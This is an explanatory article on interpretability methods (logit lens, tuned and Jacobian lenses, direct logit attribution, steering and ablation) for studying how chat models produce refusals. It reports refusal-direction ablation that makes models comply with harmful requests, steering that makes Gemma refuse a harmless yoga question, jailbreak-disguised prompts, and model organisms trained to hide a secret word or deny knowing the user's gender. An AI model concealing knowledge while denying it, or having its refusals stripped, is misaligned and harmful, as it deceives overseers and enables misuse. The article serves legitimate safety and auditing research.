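# Reading safety behavior through output tokens: what the logit lens, direct logit attribution and token steering show and miss

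## How a model produces a refusal and how its internal states become words

A refusal is a reply in which a language model declines to do what the user asked. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with serious harm and to answer other requests. The training is imperfect, so models sometimes answer dangerous requests and sometimes refuse harmless ones. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside neural networks, want to know which parts of a model produce refusals. Many of their explanations rely on measuring how strongly the model's internal states favor words that usually open a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "I cannot", over words such as "Sure".

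How much that measurement can explain depends on what happens between the request and the first word of the reply.

### From the request to the reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, give the example of a request for instructions on breaking into someone's house. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, produced a reply of 325 tokens that opened with "I cannot fulfill your request". (Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up a model's vocabulary.)

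Even in a chat, a language model only continues a sequence of tokens. Before the model runs, software wraps the request in a chat template, which adds control tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and, in many models, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. *Chat templates*, a page in the documentation for a widely used Hugging Face software library, warns that without this last marker a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), the usual starting point for later work on refusal, calls the template tokens after the request "post-instruction tokens".

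Much of the research on refusal examines these tokens, although they have no content of their own. In the transformers behind these chat models, the computation at one token position can draw only on that position and earlier ones. The computation at the last template token can therefore use the whole request and the signal that a reply is due, and it produces the probabilities for the first token of the reply.

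### The residual stream and the logits

At each token position, the model works on a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vector starts as the embedding, the learned vector for the token at that position. Every layer then adds to it twice. Attention adds first, through several parallel heads that each copy information from this and earlier positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms what has accumulated at this position and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state.

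Because layers only add, the last hidden state is a plain sum. For the last template token of the house-breaking request,

$$x^{(L+1)} = x^{(1)} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}\right),$$

where $x^{(1)}$ is the embedding, $L$ is the number of layers, and $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the vectors that the attention and the MLP of layer $l$ add. Whatever one layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do exactly that kind of clearing.

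Two operations turn this vector into words. A final normalization, $\phi$, rescales it to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, then gives each token a score, its logit:

$$z_w = u_w \cdot \phi\!\left(x^{(L+1)}\right).$$

Here $w$ is a token, $u_w$ is its row in $W_U$, and the dot product measures how far the normalized vector points along that row. The logit of "Sorry" is high when the final hidden state points along the row for "Sorry". Researchers can also apply the same two operations to a hidden state from an earlier layer, a technique called the logit lens.

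The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total over the vocabulary:

$$p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}.$$

A single logit means little on its own, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. But the difference between two logits equals the difference between the tokens' log-probabilities, as *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) points out. If the logit of "I" exceeds that of "Sure" by 3, then "I" is about twenty times as probable as "Sure", whatever the other tokens' logits are.

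The model then outputs a token, often the most probable one, and the process repeats with that token at the end of the sequence. In the example, the first token is "I", so the computation that leads to "cannot" has "I" in its input.

### Why researchers measure the first token

The most accurate way to find out whether a model refuses is to let it write the whole reply and then read it. Arditi and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per reply, which takes a lot of compute over thousands of prompts and dozens of candidate interventions. Scoring the first token takes one forward pass, a single run of the model over the prompt. The score also varies continuously, so it can show the effect of an intervention too weak to change whether the full reply is a refusal. For example, the probability of "I" as the first token can rise from 0.90 to 0.99.

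Both advantages depend largely on refusals beginning in similar ways, and in the models that researchers studied first, they usually did. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions and found that 96.1% of its replies opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7% of cases. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals of 50 harmful queries and found that all of them began with "I", and 96% with "I cannot fulfill".

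Gu and colleagues attribute the uniformity to training. People who write example refusals tend to use templates, and the later training stages reward the same opening whatever the harmful request is about. Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model (the same network before safety training), token by token along harmful answers. They found that the two models' token probabilities differed mostly at the first few tokens, which suggests that safety training acts mainly there.

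The opening words of a reply can also shape the rest of it. When Qi and colleagues made base models start their replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. This is good evidence that refusal words help to cause the rest of a refusal. Base models already learn from ordinary text that people who apologize and say they can't do something rarely go on to do it. The result doesn't show what makes a chat model choose those opening words.

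Because refusals open so uniformly, a very short list of refusal tokens can be enough to detect them. For four of the five model families that Arditi and colleagues tested, the list held one token. In Gemma 2B, the probability of "I" alone was enough to separate harmful instructions from harmless ones. Other papers use longer lists. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) compares five refusal words with five compliance words, while *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses 26 refusal entries, including "policy" and "illegal", and 21 compliance entries, including "Step 1". These lists measure slightly different things, and their refusal tokens can also appear in cooperative answers. "I" can open "I'd be glad to help", and "illegal" can appear in a helpful answer about the law.

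Reasoning models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so the first generated token may belong to the reasoning. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) therefore measured at the position just before the first visible token of the answer. In six Qwen models with reasoning switched on, the MLPs added little support for refusal words at any of the three points sampled inside the reasoning, but added a great deal at the start of the answer. A researcher who measured only inside the reasoning would have concluded that these models had almost no refusal signal.

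### Probes, directions and interventions

Token scores are one tool among several, and most disputes about them turn on comparisons with the others.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a request is harmful, from hidden states or from the vectors that layers add. An accurate probe shows that the information is present in a form the classifier can extract, but not that the model uses that information. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, also notes that a probe can reach high accuracy too easily when hidden states have many dimensions.

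The refusal direction is a vector in the space of hidden states. To find it, Arditi and colleagues averaged the hidden states for 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the same method with 450 prompts of each kind.

Steering means adding a vector to the hidden states while the model runs. When Arditi and colleagues added the refusal direction to the hidden states of 13 chat models, the models began to refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

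Ablation means removing part of a model's computation, such as one head's output or the part of each hidden state that lies along a chosen direction, to see what changes. In the same 13 models, ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests.

*MicroLens* (2026) defines patching as replacing an internal value with the value the same component had on another prompt. Weng and colleagues took the attention outputs of selected layers from runs on harmful requests and inserted them into runs on matched harmless requests. With reasoning off, Gemma4-12B refused 58 of 100 harmless requests after patching, up from 14.

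The refusal direction depends partly on the first-token refusal score. Each pair of layer and post-instruction token has a candidate direction, and Arditi and colleagues used the score to choose among the candidates and to filter their prompts. They then checked the chosen direction on complete replies, and the evidence linking it to behavior comes from that check.

### Four things a safety measurement can be about

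A paper that reports a "safety signal" inside a model may be describing any of the following:

1. Recognition: the hidden states carry information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones.
2. Decision: some internal state settles whether the model will refuse, so that changing this state changes the outcome.
3. Phrasing: the reply opens with particular words.
4. The full reply: the finished text withholds what the user asked for, or supplies it.

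In an easy case, all four occur together. The house-breaking request is plainly harmful, the model refuses, it opens with "I cannot", and the remaining tokens contain no instructions. But each can occur without the next.

Recognizing a harmful request is separate from refusing it, even before safety training. Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models. Further training did not systematically improve detection, but in all 18 pairs it increased the extra support that MLP layers gave to refusal words on harmful requests.

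Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used steering to study the same split. They extracted a harmfulness direction at the last token of the request and a refusal direction at the last token of the template. Steering along either direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To tell the two apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No", which the researchers interpreted as an unchanged judgment of harm. *HARC* (2026) also finds that the two directions are separable.

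The second half of that test is weaker than the first. A push toward refusal phrasing would favor "No", so the answer might have stayed "No" whatever happened to the judgment. The "Certainly" result doesn't have this problem, because it runs against refusal phrasing. In a comment on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' own post about the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader raised the related objection that answering "No" is not declining to answer. The researchers agreed that steering along the refusal direction may elicit refusal tokens directly, which is shallower than a true refusal, and they left open whether models represent "declining to answer" as a concept. Arditi and colleagues had been similarly cautious, writing that the meaning of their directions "remains unclear". Gemma's warning about yoga may therefore not be evidence that steering made the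 model represent yoga as dangerous, because a claim of danger usually follows the words "I am unable to".

A refusal phrase can also be a poor guide to the full reply. Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of twelve stock phrases. They acknowledged that this matching does not show whether the rest of the text is harmful, so they had a second model, Llama Guard 2, classify the complete replies. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, had the opposite problem with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They measured refusal by the log-probability of "I can't" and compared it with a language model's labels for the full replies. The phrase was very improbable even for prompts that the model refused. On harmful prompts, the cutoff that best separated refusals from answers was a predicted log-probability of about −28, or a probability of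 less than one in a trillion.

Suppose a researcher finds an attention head that raises the logits of "I" and "Sorry" on harmful requests. The head may be part of the computation that determines whether the model refuses. Or earlier layers may have already determined that, and the head only supplies the usual opening, in which case the model would still refuse without it, but in other words. Both explanations predict the same token score. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* states this limit, describing its own readout as a "lexical margin rather than completed-answer semantic safety". To find out whether a given head's score identifies the cause of a refusal or only its wording, researchers have to intervene on the head and read the model's complete replies.

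## Reading a hidden state as refusal words

### The logit lens, step by step

The logit lens dates from 2020, when the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist decoded the intermediate hidden states of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily toward the model's final answer from layer to layer.

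To use the lens on a refusal, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model over a harmful request, chat template included, and save the hidden state at the last template token after each layer.
2. Apply the final normalization $\phi$ and then the unembedding $W_U$ to each saved state.
3. List the tokens with the highest logits at each layer, or look up the logits of chosen refusal tokens.

For a model with 32 layers this gives 32 short lists of words. The last list is the model's real prediction for the first token of the reply. The other 31 are predictions the model never makes, and their meaning depends on what the lens leaves out. The final hidden state equals the state entering layer $\ell$ plus everything that the remaining layers write:

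$$x^{(L+1)} = x^{(\ell)} + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right).$$

The lens drops the sum:

$$z\!\left(x^{(\ell)}\right) = W_U\,\phi\!\left(x^{(\ell)}\right).$$

The logit lens gives the logits that the model would produce if every remaining layer added nothing. *U-Space* (2026) describes this as treating the remaining layers as the identity, a function that returns its input unchanged. If "Sorry" has the highest logit at layer 20, the hidden state there already points along the unembedding matrix's row for "Sorry" more than along any other token's row. This doesn't show whether layers 21 to 32 use that information.

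### The refusal evidence score

Lists of words are hard to compare across hundreds of prompts, so researchers usually reduce them to a number. Weng and colleagues choose a set of refusal tokens $\mathcal{R}$ and a set of compliance tokens $\mathcal{C}$ and define the refusal evidence score of a hidden state $h$ as

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} \;-\; \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

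The softmax denominator cancels in this difference, so the score is the logarithm of a ratio, the lens's total probability for refusal tokens divided by its total probability for compliance tokens.

For example, suppose there are two tokens of each kind. Before some layer, the refusal tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.0, and the compliance tokens have 1.5 and 0.5. The first logarithm is $\log(e^{2.0}+e^{1.0}) \approx 2.31$ and the second is $\log(e^{1.5}+e^{0.5}) \approx 1.81$, so the score is 0.5. This means the refusal tokens have about 1.6 times the total probability of the compliance tokens. If the layer then raises the refusal logits to 5.0 and 4.0 and leaves the others alone, the score becomes 3.5 and the ratio rises to about 33. We attribute the 3.0 increase in the score to the layer.

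Weng and colleagues call this difference the refusal writing score. They compute it separately for the attention and the MLP of each layer, by scoring the residual stream just before and just after each one adds its output. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the refusal writing scores add up exactly to the total rise between the embedding and the final hidden state.

The accounting is exact, but the score doesn't show which logits changed or how probable the tokens are. A layer can raise the score without raising any refusal logit. Leaving the refusal logits at 2.0 and 1.0 and lowering the compliance logits to −1.5 and −2.5 would also have raised it by 3.0. The score also depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. It is 3.5 when refusal tokens have 66% of the probability and compliance tokens have 2%, and also when the figures are 0.033% and 0.001% and nearly all the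 probability is on unrelated words. The second case is a real possibility in middle layers.

Some layers might also raise "I" or "Sorry" on every prompt. Weng and colleagues therefore average a layer's writing score over harmful prompts and subtract its average over harmless ones. They also repeat the measurement with 16 matched control vocabularies, to check that the MLPs of safety-trained models don't simply write more strongly toward all words. (They don't: the ratio of refusal writing to control writing rose from 1.1 before post-training to 4.2 after it.)

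### Why readings from intermediate layers can mislead

Training adjusts $\phi$ and $W_U$ to work on final hidden states, but the lens applies them to earlier states, which the model never passes to them. Belrose and colleagues found several ways this goes wrong.

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization to hidden states from earlier layers. If later layers add vectors that are far from zero on average, the model may come to rely on that average as a constant offset. An earlier hidden state lacks this offset, so it is unlike what the unembedding normally receives. Hidden states also tend to contain a few coordinates with very large variance, unevenly spread across layers. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, two such coordinates appear at layer 4. Normalization divides by a measure of the vector's overall size, so a few very large coordinates can shrink the contribution of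 all the others to the readout.

Early layers may also represent the same information along different directions from later layers. Belrose and colleagues compared how the coordinates of hidden states vary together at each layer. They found that these patterns differ more between layers that are further apart, and often change sharply at the final layer. A hidden state could therefore carry a strong refusal signal that doesn't lie along the row for "Sorry" until a later layer moves it there.

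Finally, the lens is biased toward some tokens whatever the prompt. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over a large body of text and compared them with the model's own average predictions. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the two differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens failed more crudely on BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

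If the lens overrates "I" at layer 15 by the same amount on every prompt, subtracting the harmless average from the refusal scores removes most of the error. Subtraction doesn't correct for directions that drift between layers. If a layer writes refusal information along a direction the unembedding can't yet read, the lens gives that layer no credit and gives all of it to the later layer that turns the information toward the refusal words. Weng and colleagues find the largest MLP contributions near the end of the network. Their result may well be right, but the lens alone can't establish it, because a readout built for the end of the network would favor late layers even if the contributions were spread more evenly.

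### The tuned lens and later corrections

Belrose and colleagues proposed a repair, the tuned lens. For each layer $\ell$ they train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ that translate that layer's hidden states into the form the unembedding expects:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = W_U\,\phi\!\left(A_\ell h + b_\ell\right).$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates the average of what later layers add, and the matrix $A_\ell$ corrects for the drift in directions. Training keeps the model frozen and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's prediction. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the lens is trained to match the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts about the text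 that the model hasn't learned.

Training the lens sharply reduced the bias and brought the decoded predictions closer to the final ones at every depth. Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens relies on the same information as the model. They searched for the directions whose removal most changed the lens's output, then removed those directions from the running model. In Pythia 410M, at layer 18, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and they found no direction that had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. A lens trained on a base model also carries over to its chat version, which is useful for work on refusal. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B did about as well on the conversations of Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from LLaMA 13B, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

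Belrose and colleagues also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that tell a model to ignore its instructions. A detector that used the decoded predictions from every layer was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. But a simpler detector, which used the hidden state from one middle layer without decoding it into words, did better than the tuned lens on two tasks and worse on one. Decoding a hidden state into words makes it easier for people to read, but may not help with detection.

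Later tests gave mixed results on how much the correction matters. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), replacing the logit lens with tuned lenses made little difference on 100 yes-or-no questions, though the test used a single training seed. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the hidden states that language models compute for images. The tuned lens did 1.8 percentage points better in one of four pairings of language model and image encoder, and worse in the other three. In one of those three, the share of readable image positions fell by 31 to 44 points in the last layers.

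The tuned lens might itself favor common words. To test this, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) trained lenses with the most frequent token's influence on training cut to a thousandth of its usual level. That token still dominated the early-layer predictions, so the paper concluded that early hidden states really do favor common tokens. "I" is a common token, so when it ranks first in an early layer, it may be a default guess unrelated to the request.

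The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can use any correlation that helps it do so. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites a finding that, on prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the final answer. The equivalent error would be easy to miss with refusal. Suppose an early layer represents only that a request is violent. If violent requests usually lead to "I cannot", a tuned lens trained on such conversations could decode "I" from that layer before the model has computed anything about refusing. The lens would then be acting as a probe for harmfulness, even though its output would look like the start of a refusal.

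Both lenses miss information that later layers have yet to transform. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes the case of an attention head that scores low with both lenses because its output favors the right answer only after a later MLP processes it.

The Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, tries to take the later layers into account. A researcher asks how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ would shift the final hidden states, at the same position and at later ones. The answer is a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian. Averaging it over many prompts and positions gives a matrix $J_\ell$, and the lens decodes

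$$W_U\,\phi\!\left(J_\ell h\right).$$

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the averaging as a way to separate the model's general disposition to say a word from the effects of one context. Because the derivatives cover later positions, the lens can pick up words that the hidden state makes likely further into the reply. That could help with refusals, where the first token is often an uninformative "I" and the reason comes later.

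It is still a linear approximation to nonlinear layers, and it still decodes single tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this remains a problem for a word like "photoperiodism", which the vocabulary may split into several pieces. According to the same survey, the decoded words are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier layers decode to noise, and later ones to the model's upcoming output. *U-Space* also describes another variant, the R-Lens, which limits the build-up of errors in the derivatives and reads earlier layers more cleanly.

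### An early account of refusal, layer by layer

The plain logit lens remains the usual choice in work on refusal. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, used it to give one of the first layer-by-layer accounts of how a model processes a harmful request. They describe three stages. Early layers detect that the request is harmful, middle layers form a rough positive or negative guess, and late layers refine that guess into the opening words of an answer or a refusal.

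The evidence for the first stage comes from probes, simple classifiers that Zhou and colleagues trained on the hidden state at the last position in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After a few layers, the probes separated harmful from normal prompts with over 95% accuracy, in base models as well as chat models. A control experiment in the paper's appendix weakens this result. The harmful prompts came from public test sets, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had written the normal ones. When Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of classifier to tell GPT-4's harmless prompts from Claude's, its accuracy averaged 94% to 97% across layers. The original probes could therefore have separated harmful from normal prompts partly by their source.

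The evidence for the second stage comes from the logit lens. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the lens decodes the first layers into meaningless tokens. It decodes layers from about 16 to 24 into words that Zhou and colleagues sort by hand into negative ones ("sorry", "unable", "illegal") and positive ones ("Sure", "glad", "steps"). They call these words "emotions", which they define only as whether a reply accepts or rejects the request. In the base model, the middle layers instead decode into formatting words such as "answer" for both harmful and normal prompts, so Zhou and colleagues attribute the second stage to safety training.

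To put a number on the pattern, they collect the top five tokens at a layer for each of $N$ harmful prompts and find the five tokens that appear most often. Their consistency score is the average share of prompts on which those tokens appear:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t\in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N},$$

where $T_\ell$ holds the five most frequent tokens and $f_\ell(t)$ counts the prompts that have token $t$ in their top five. If every prompt gives the same five tokens, the score is 1. Averaged over eight middle layers, it ran from 0.25 for Vicuna-7B to 0.81 for Llama-2-13B-Chat. Models with higher scores complied with harmful requests less often. The correlation was −0.516 for plain harmful requests and −0.810 for requests disguised to get past the model's safety training.

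Seven models are too few to support much, and a correlation of −0.516 could easily be chance. The stronger correlation comes mostly from a contrast between developers: Meta's three Llama chat models all have consistency above 0.5 and rarely comply, while the two Vicuna and two Mistral models all score below 0.5 and comply often. Among those four, the negative relationship disappears. The formula also doesn't measure whether the shared tokens are negative, so a lens that favored the same five irrelevant tokens on every prompt would score a perfect 1. The bias that Belrose and colleagues measured would raise the score in the same way.

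Zhou and colleagues also altered a middle-layer hidden state, and all seven models then complied with more of the harmful requests, so something in those states matters for refusal. But the intervention changed everything the state carried, not only the words that the lens decodes. The three stages are a reasonable hypothesis, but the decoded words are the weakest evidence for it.

### Testing the lens on a concealed word

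Nobody knows in advance what the correct reading of a middle layer is for a refusal. Researchers can instead test the lens on a model they have trained to hold information they chose, and check whether the lens reveals it.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model, to play a guessing game. Each version hints at one secret word without ever saying it. The word appears nowhere in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints. The researchers applied the logit lens to the layer 32 hidden states for every token of a reply, averaged each vocabulary token's probability over the reply, discarded tokens the model had written, and kept the one or five most probable. In a model whose word was "smile", the probability of "smile" peaked around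 layers 30 to 37, and such peaks often fell on unremarkable tokens such as "a" or "the".

They compared the lens with sparse autoencoders and with methods that use only the model's text. Sparse autoencoders are separately trained networks that break a hidden state into many features, which researchers can try to label. They gave each method ten attempts per model.

| Method | Found the word in at least one of ten attempts | Correct over all attempts |
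|---|---|---|
| Asking for the word directly | 0% | 0% |
| Prompts crafted to extract the word | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top feature | 35% | 12% |
| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, top five features | 55% | 35% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, after some play | 70% | 57.5% |
| Another language model guessing from the hints | 95% | 54.5% |

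The lens recovers a secret word that the model never writes, but it does so under favorable conditions. Every secret was a single token, and Cywiński and colleagues suggest that this may be why the lens beat the autoencoder. They also chose layer 32 because the secret word often appeared there. An investigator who didn't know the word couldn't have chosen the layer this way. Even with these advantages, the lens's top guess was wrong five times in six, and a second model that only read the hints did far better.

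*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, used a harder test and got worse results. The team mixed ten times as much unrelated chat into the training data. An earlier draft had left this chat out, and the narrow training had filled the hidden states with traces of the secret, which made the lens look unrealistically good. The team gave the decoded tokens to a smaller model, the auditor, which had to name the secret. Tokens decoded while the secret-keeping model was giving hints still helped the auditor, but tokens from the original model, before it learned any secret, did not.

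When the auditor's prompt asked for the secret outright, hardly any method recovered the concealed word. Cywiński and colleagues' explanation is that a model can decline to reveal its secret without internally retrieving it, so the lens had little to find in most of these replies. This matters for all lens work on refusal. *Activation Oracles* (2025) includes the same game in its evaluation of secret-keeping models. There, the best existing interpretability method found the word only 4% of the time, while a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states found it 21% of the time.

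### One word or a policy

A concealed word such as "smile" is close to the best possible target for the logit lens, because it has its own row in the unembedding and researchers can check the answer. Safety researchers often want to find policies, such as "refuse if the request could help someone hurt people", and no token's row corresponds to a policy like that.

The follow-up study included two secrets that were closer to policies. One model obeyed an encoded instruction in its prompt, such as to reply in Polish or in three sentences. Another tailored its advice for one gender while denying that it knew the user's gender. The decoded tokens generally helped the auditor with these too. According to *Activation Oracles*, among methods that use internal states, those based on the logit lens had worked best for the encoded instruction and autoencoders had worked best for gender. For gender,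 a similar method, comparing hidden states with token embeddings, sometimes turned up words for both men and women and misled the auditor. The decoded tokens' successes make sense if a policy tends to bring a telltale word with it. An instruction to write in Polish could well leave "Polish" or a Polish word near the top of the list, but an instruction to be slightly less helpful about chemistry might leave nothing so recognizable.

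The revealing words may also be ones a researcher would not think to list. *Diff Mining* (2026) searched for tokens whose logits changed between a model and its fine-tuned version. For a model trained to hide "smile", the search returned "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis", because the training had suppressed "smile". A person could guess the hidden word from those results, but a score that tracked only the logit of "smile" would not have revealed it.

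Most refusal scores track a fixed list of tokens, so they produce a number even at layers where the model's handling of the request has nothing to do with those words. A score near zero at layer 10 could mean either that the model hasn't yet detected the harm, or that it has already computed a decision to refuse but not the wording. Without a fixed list, an investigator has to read the decoded tokens themselves. *AuditBench* (2026) uses the lens this way on models with hidden behaviors, giving an auditing agent the decoded tokens only from positions where they differ strongly from the model's final prediction.

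## Crediting attention heads and layers with refusal words

The logit lens decodes the residual stream as a whole, so it can show that "Sorry" is the top token at layer 25, but not which head or MLP is responsible. Direct logit attribution scores each component's output separately. The calculation is simple, and exact under one assumption about the final normalization, but the scores are easy to overinterpret.

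### A logit as a sum of shares

The final hidden state is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP. Call these vectors $c_1, \dots, c_n$. If the model applied the unembedding directly to their sum, the logit of "Sorry" would be the sum of each vector's dot product with the unembedding row for "Sorry", and each dot product would be that vector's contribution.

The final normalization comes in between. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, work through a common version called RMSNorm. It divides the vector by $\sigma$, a measure of the vector's overall size, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The constants cause no trouble, since they can go into the unembedding rows. But $\sigma$ depends on all the components together. McGrath and colleagues hold it at the value it had in the actual run, which gives

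$$z_w = u_w\cdot\frac{c_1+\dots+c_n}{\sigma} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{u_w\cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

Component $i$'s share of the logit is $u_w\cdot c_i/\sigma$, and the shares add up to the logit.

A share of a single logit, like the logit itself, means little on its own, because the head may have raised every token equally. McGrath and colleagues deal with this by subtracting the average logit over the vocabulary. For refusals it is more natural to subtract the logit of a compliance token:

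$$A_i = \frac{(u_{\text{Sorry}}-u_{\text{Sure}})\cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

Anything a component adds equally to both tokens' logits now cancels, and the shares add up to the log of the ratio between the two probabilities. But the result depends on which two tokens are compared. As with the refusal evidence score, lowering "Sure" counts as much as raising "Sorry", and a head that raises only "I" gets no credit.

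Weng and colleagues' refusal writing score is similar to direct logit attribution, but it recomputes the normalization at every step, whereas direct logit attribution uses one scale throughout and only the vector each component adds.

### A head that gets no credit

Consider a toy model with two components, and ignore normalization by setting $\sigma$ to 1. On a harmful request, an early head writes 2 on a "harm" axis. No token's unembedding row has any component along this axis. A late MLP then writes

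$$3\times\max(0,\ \text{harm}-1)$$

on another axis, where the row for "Sorry" has +1 and the row for "Sure" has −1. With harm at 2, the MLP writes 3, so the logits are 3 and −3 and the difference is 6. Attribution credits all 6 to the MLP and nothing to the head.

| Run | Harm axis | MLP output | "Sorry" minus "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP removed | 2 | 0 | 0 |

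Removing the head also removes all 6, because the MLP's input no longer exceeds its threshold. McGrath and colleagues describe the two results with terms from causal inference. A component's total effect is the change in the output when a researcher alters the component and lets everything after it respond. Its direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its original output. The head's direct effect is 0 and its total effect is 6. For the MLP, both are 6. The total effects add up to 12, but the model's logit difference is only 6, so they can't be shares of that difference. With $\sigma$ held fixed, direct logit attribution gives the direct effect of replacing a component's output with zeros.

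The direct effect is also zero, by construction, for everything at earlier token positions. A head at a token in the request can influence the first word of the reply only if a later head copies information from that token to the position where the reply begins. Zhao and colleagues found their harmfulness direction at the last token of the request. Direct logit attribution assigns no credit for "Sorry" to the components that compute harmfulness there, even if the refusal depends on them.

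Real models contain components like the toy head. McGrath and colleagues measured total and direct effects in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete played. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so a ranking by direct logit attribution would have put them at the bottom.

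### Later layers that make up for a removal

McGrath and colleagues found that in Chinchilla, for most layers and prompts, a layer's total effect is smaller than its direct effect. The toy head shows the reverse, which seems more natural, because removing a component destroys its own contribution and may also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

To see why, they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt and remeasured the direct effect of every later layer. When they did this to layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the logit of the original top token, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which lowered that logit in the intact model, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of what the replacement had taken from the logit.

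Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same thing for single heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens from the data that Pythia-1B was trained on. They measure repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed head's direct effect. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. No fixed correction factor would fix this, because the amount varies widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the repair exceeds the original contribution, so the model does better without the head. For some heads with a sizable direct effect, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relationship between that effect and the result of removal.

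If a model fully compensates for the removal of a head, the head may be irrelevant, or it may be important but have a backup. A head can help produce a particular answer even if the model would have given the same answer without it.

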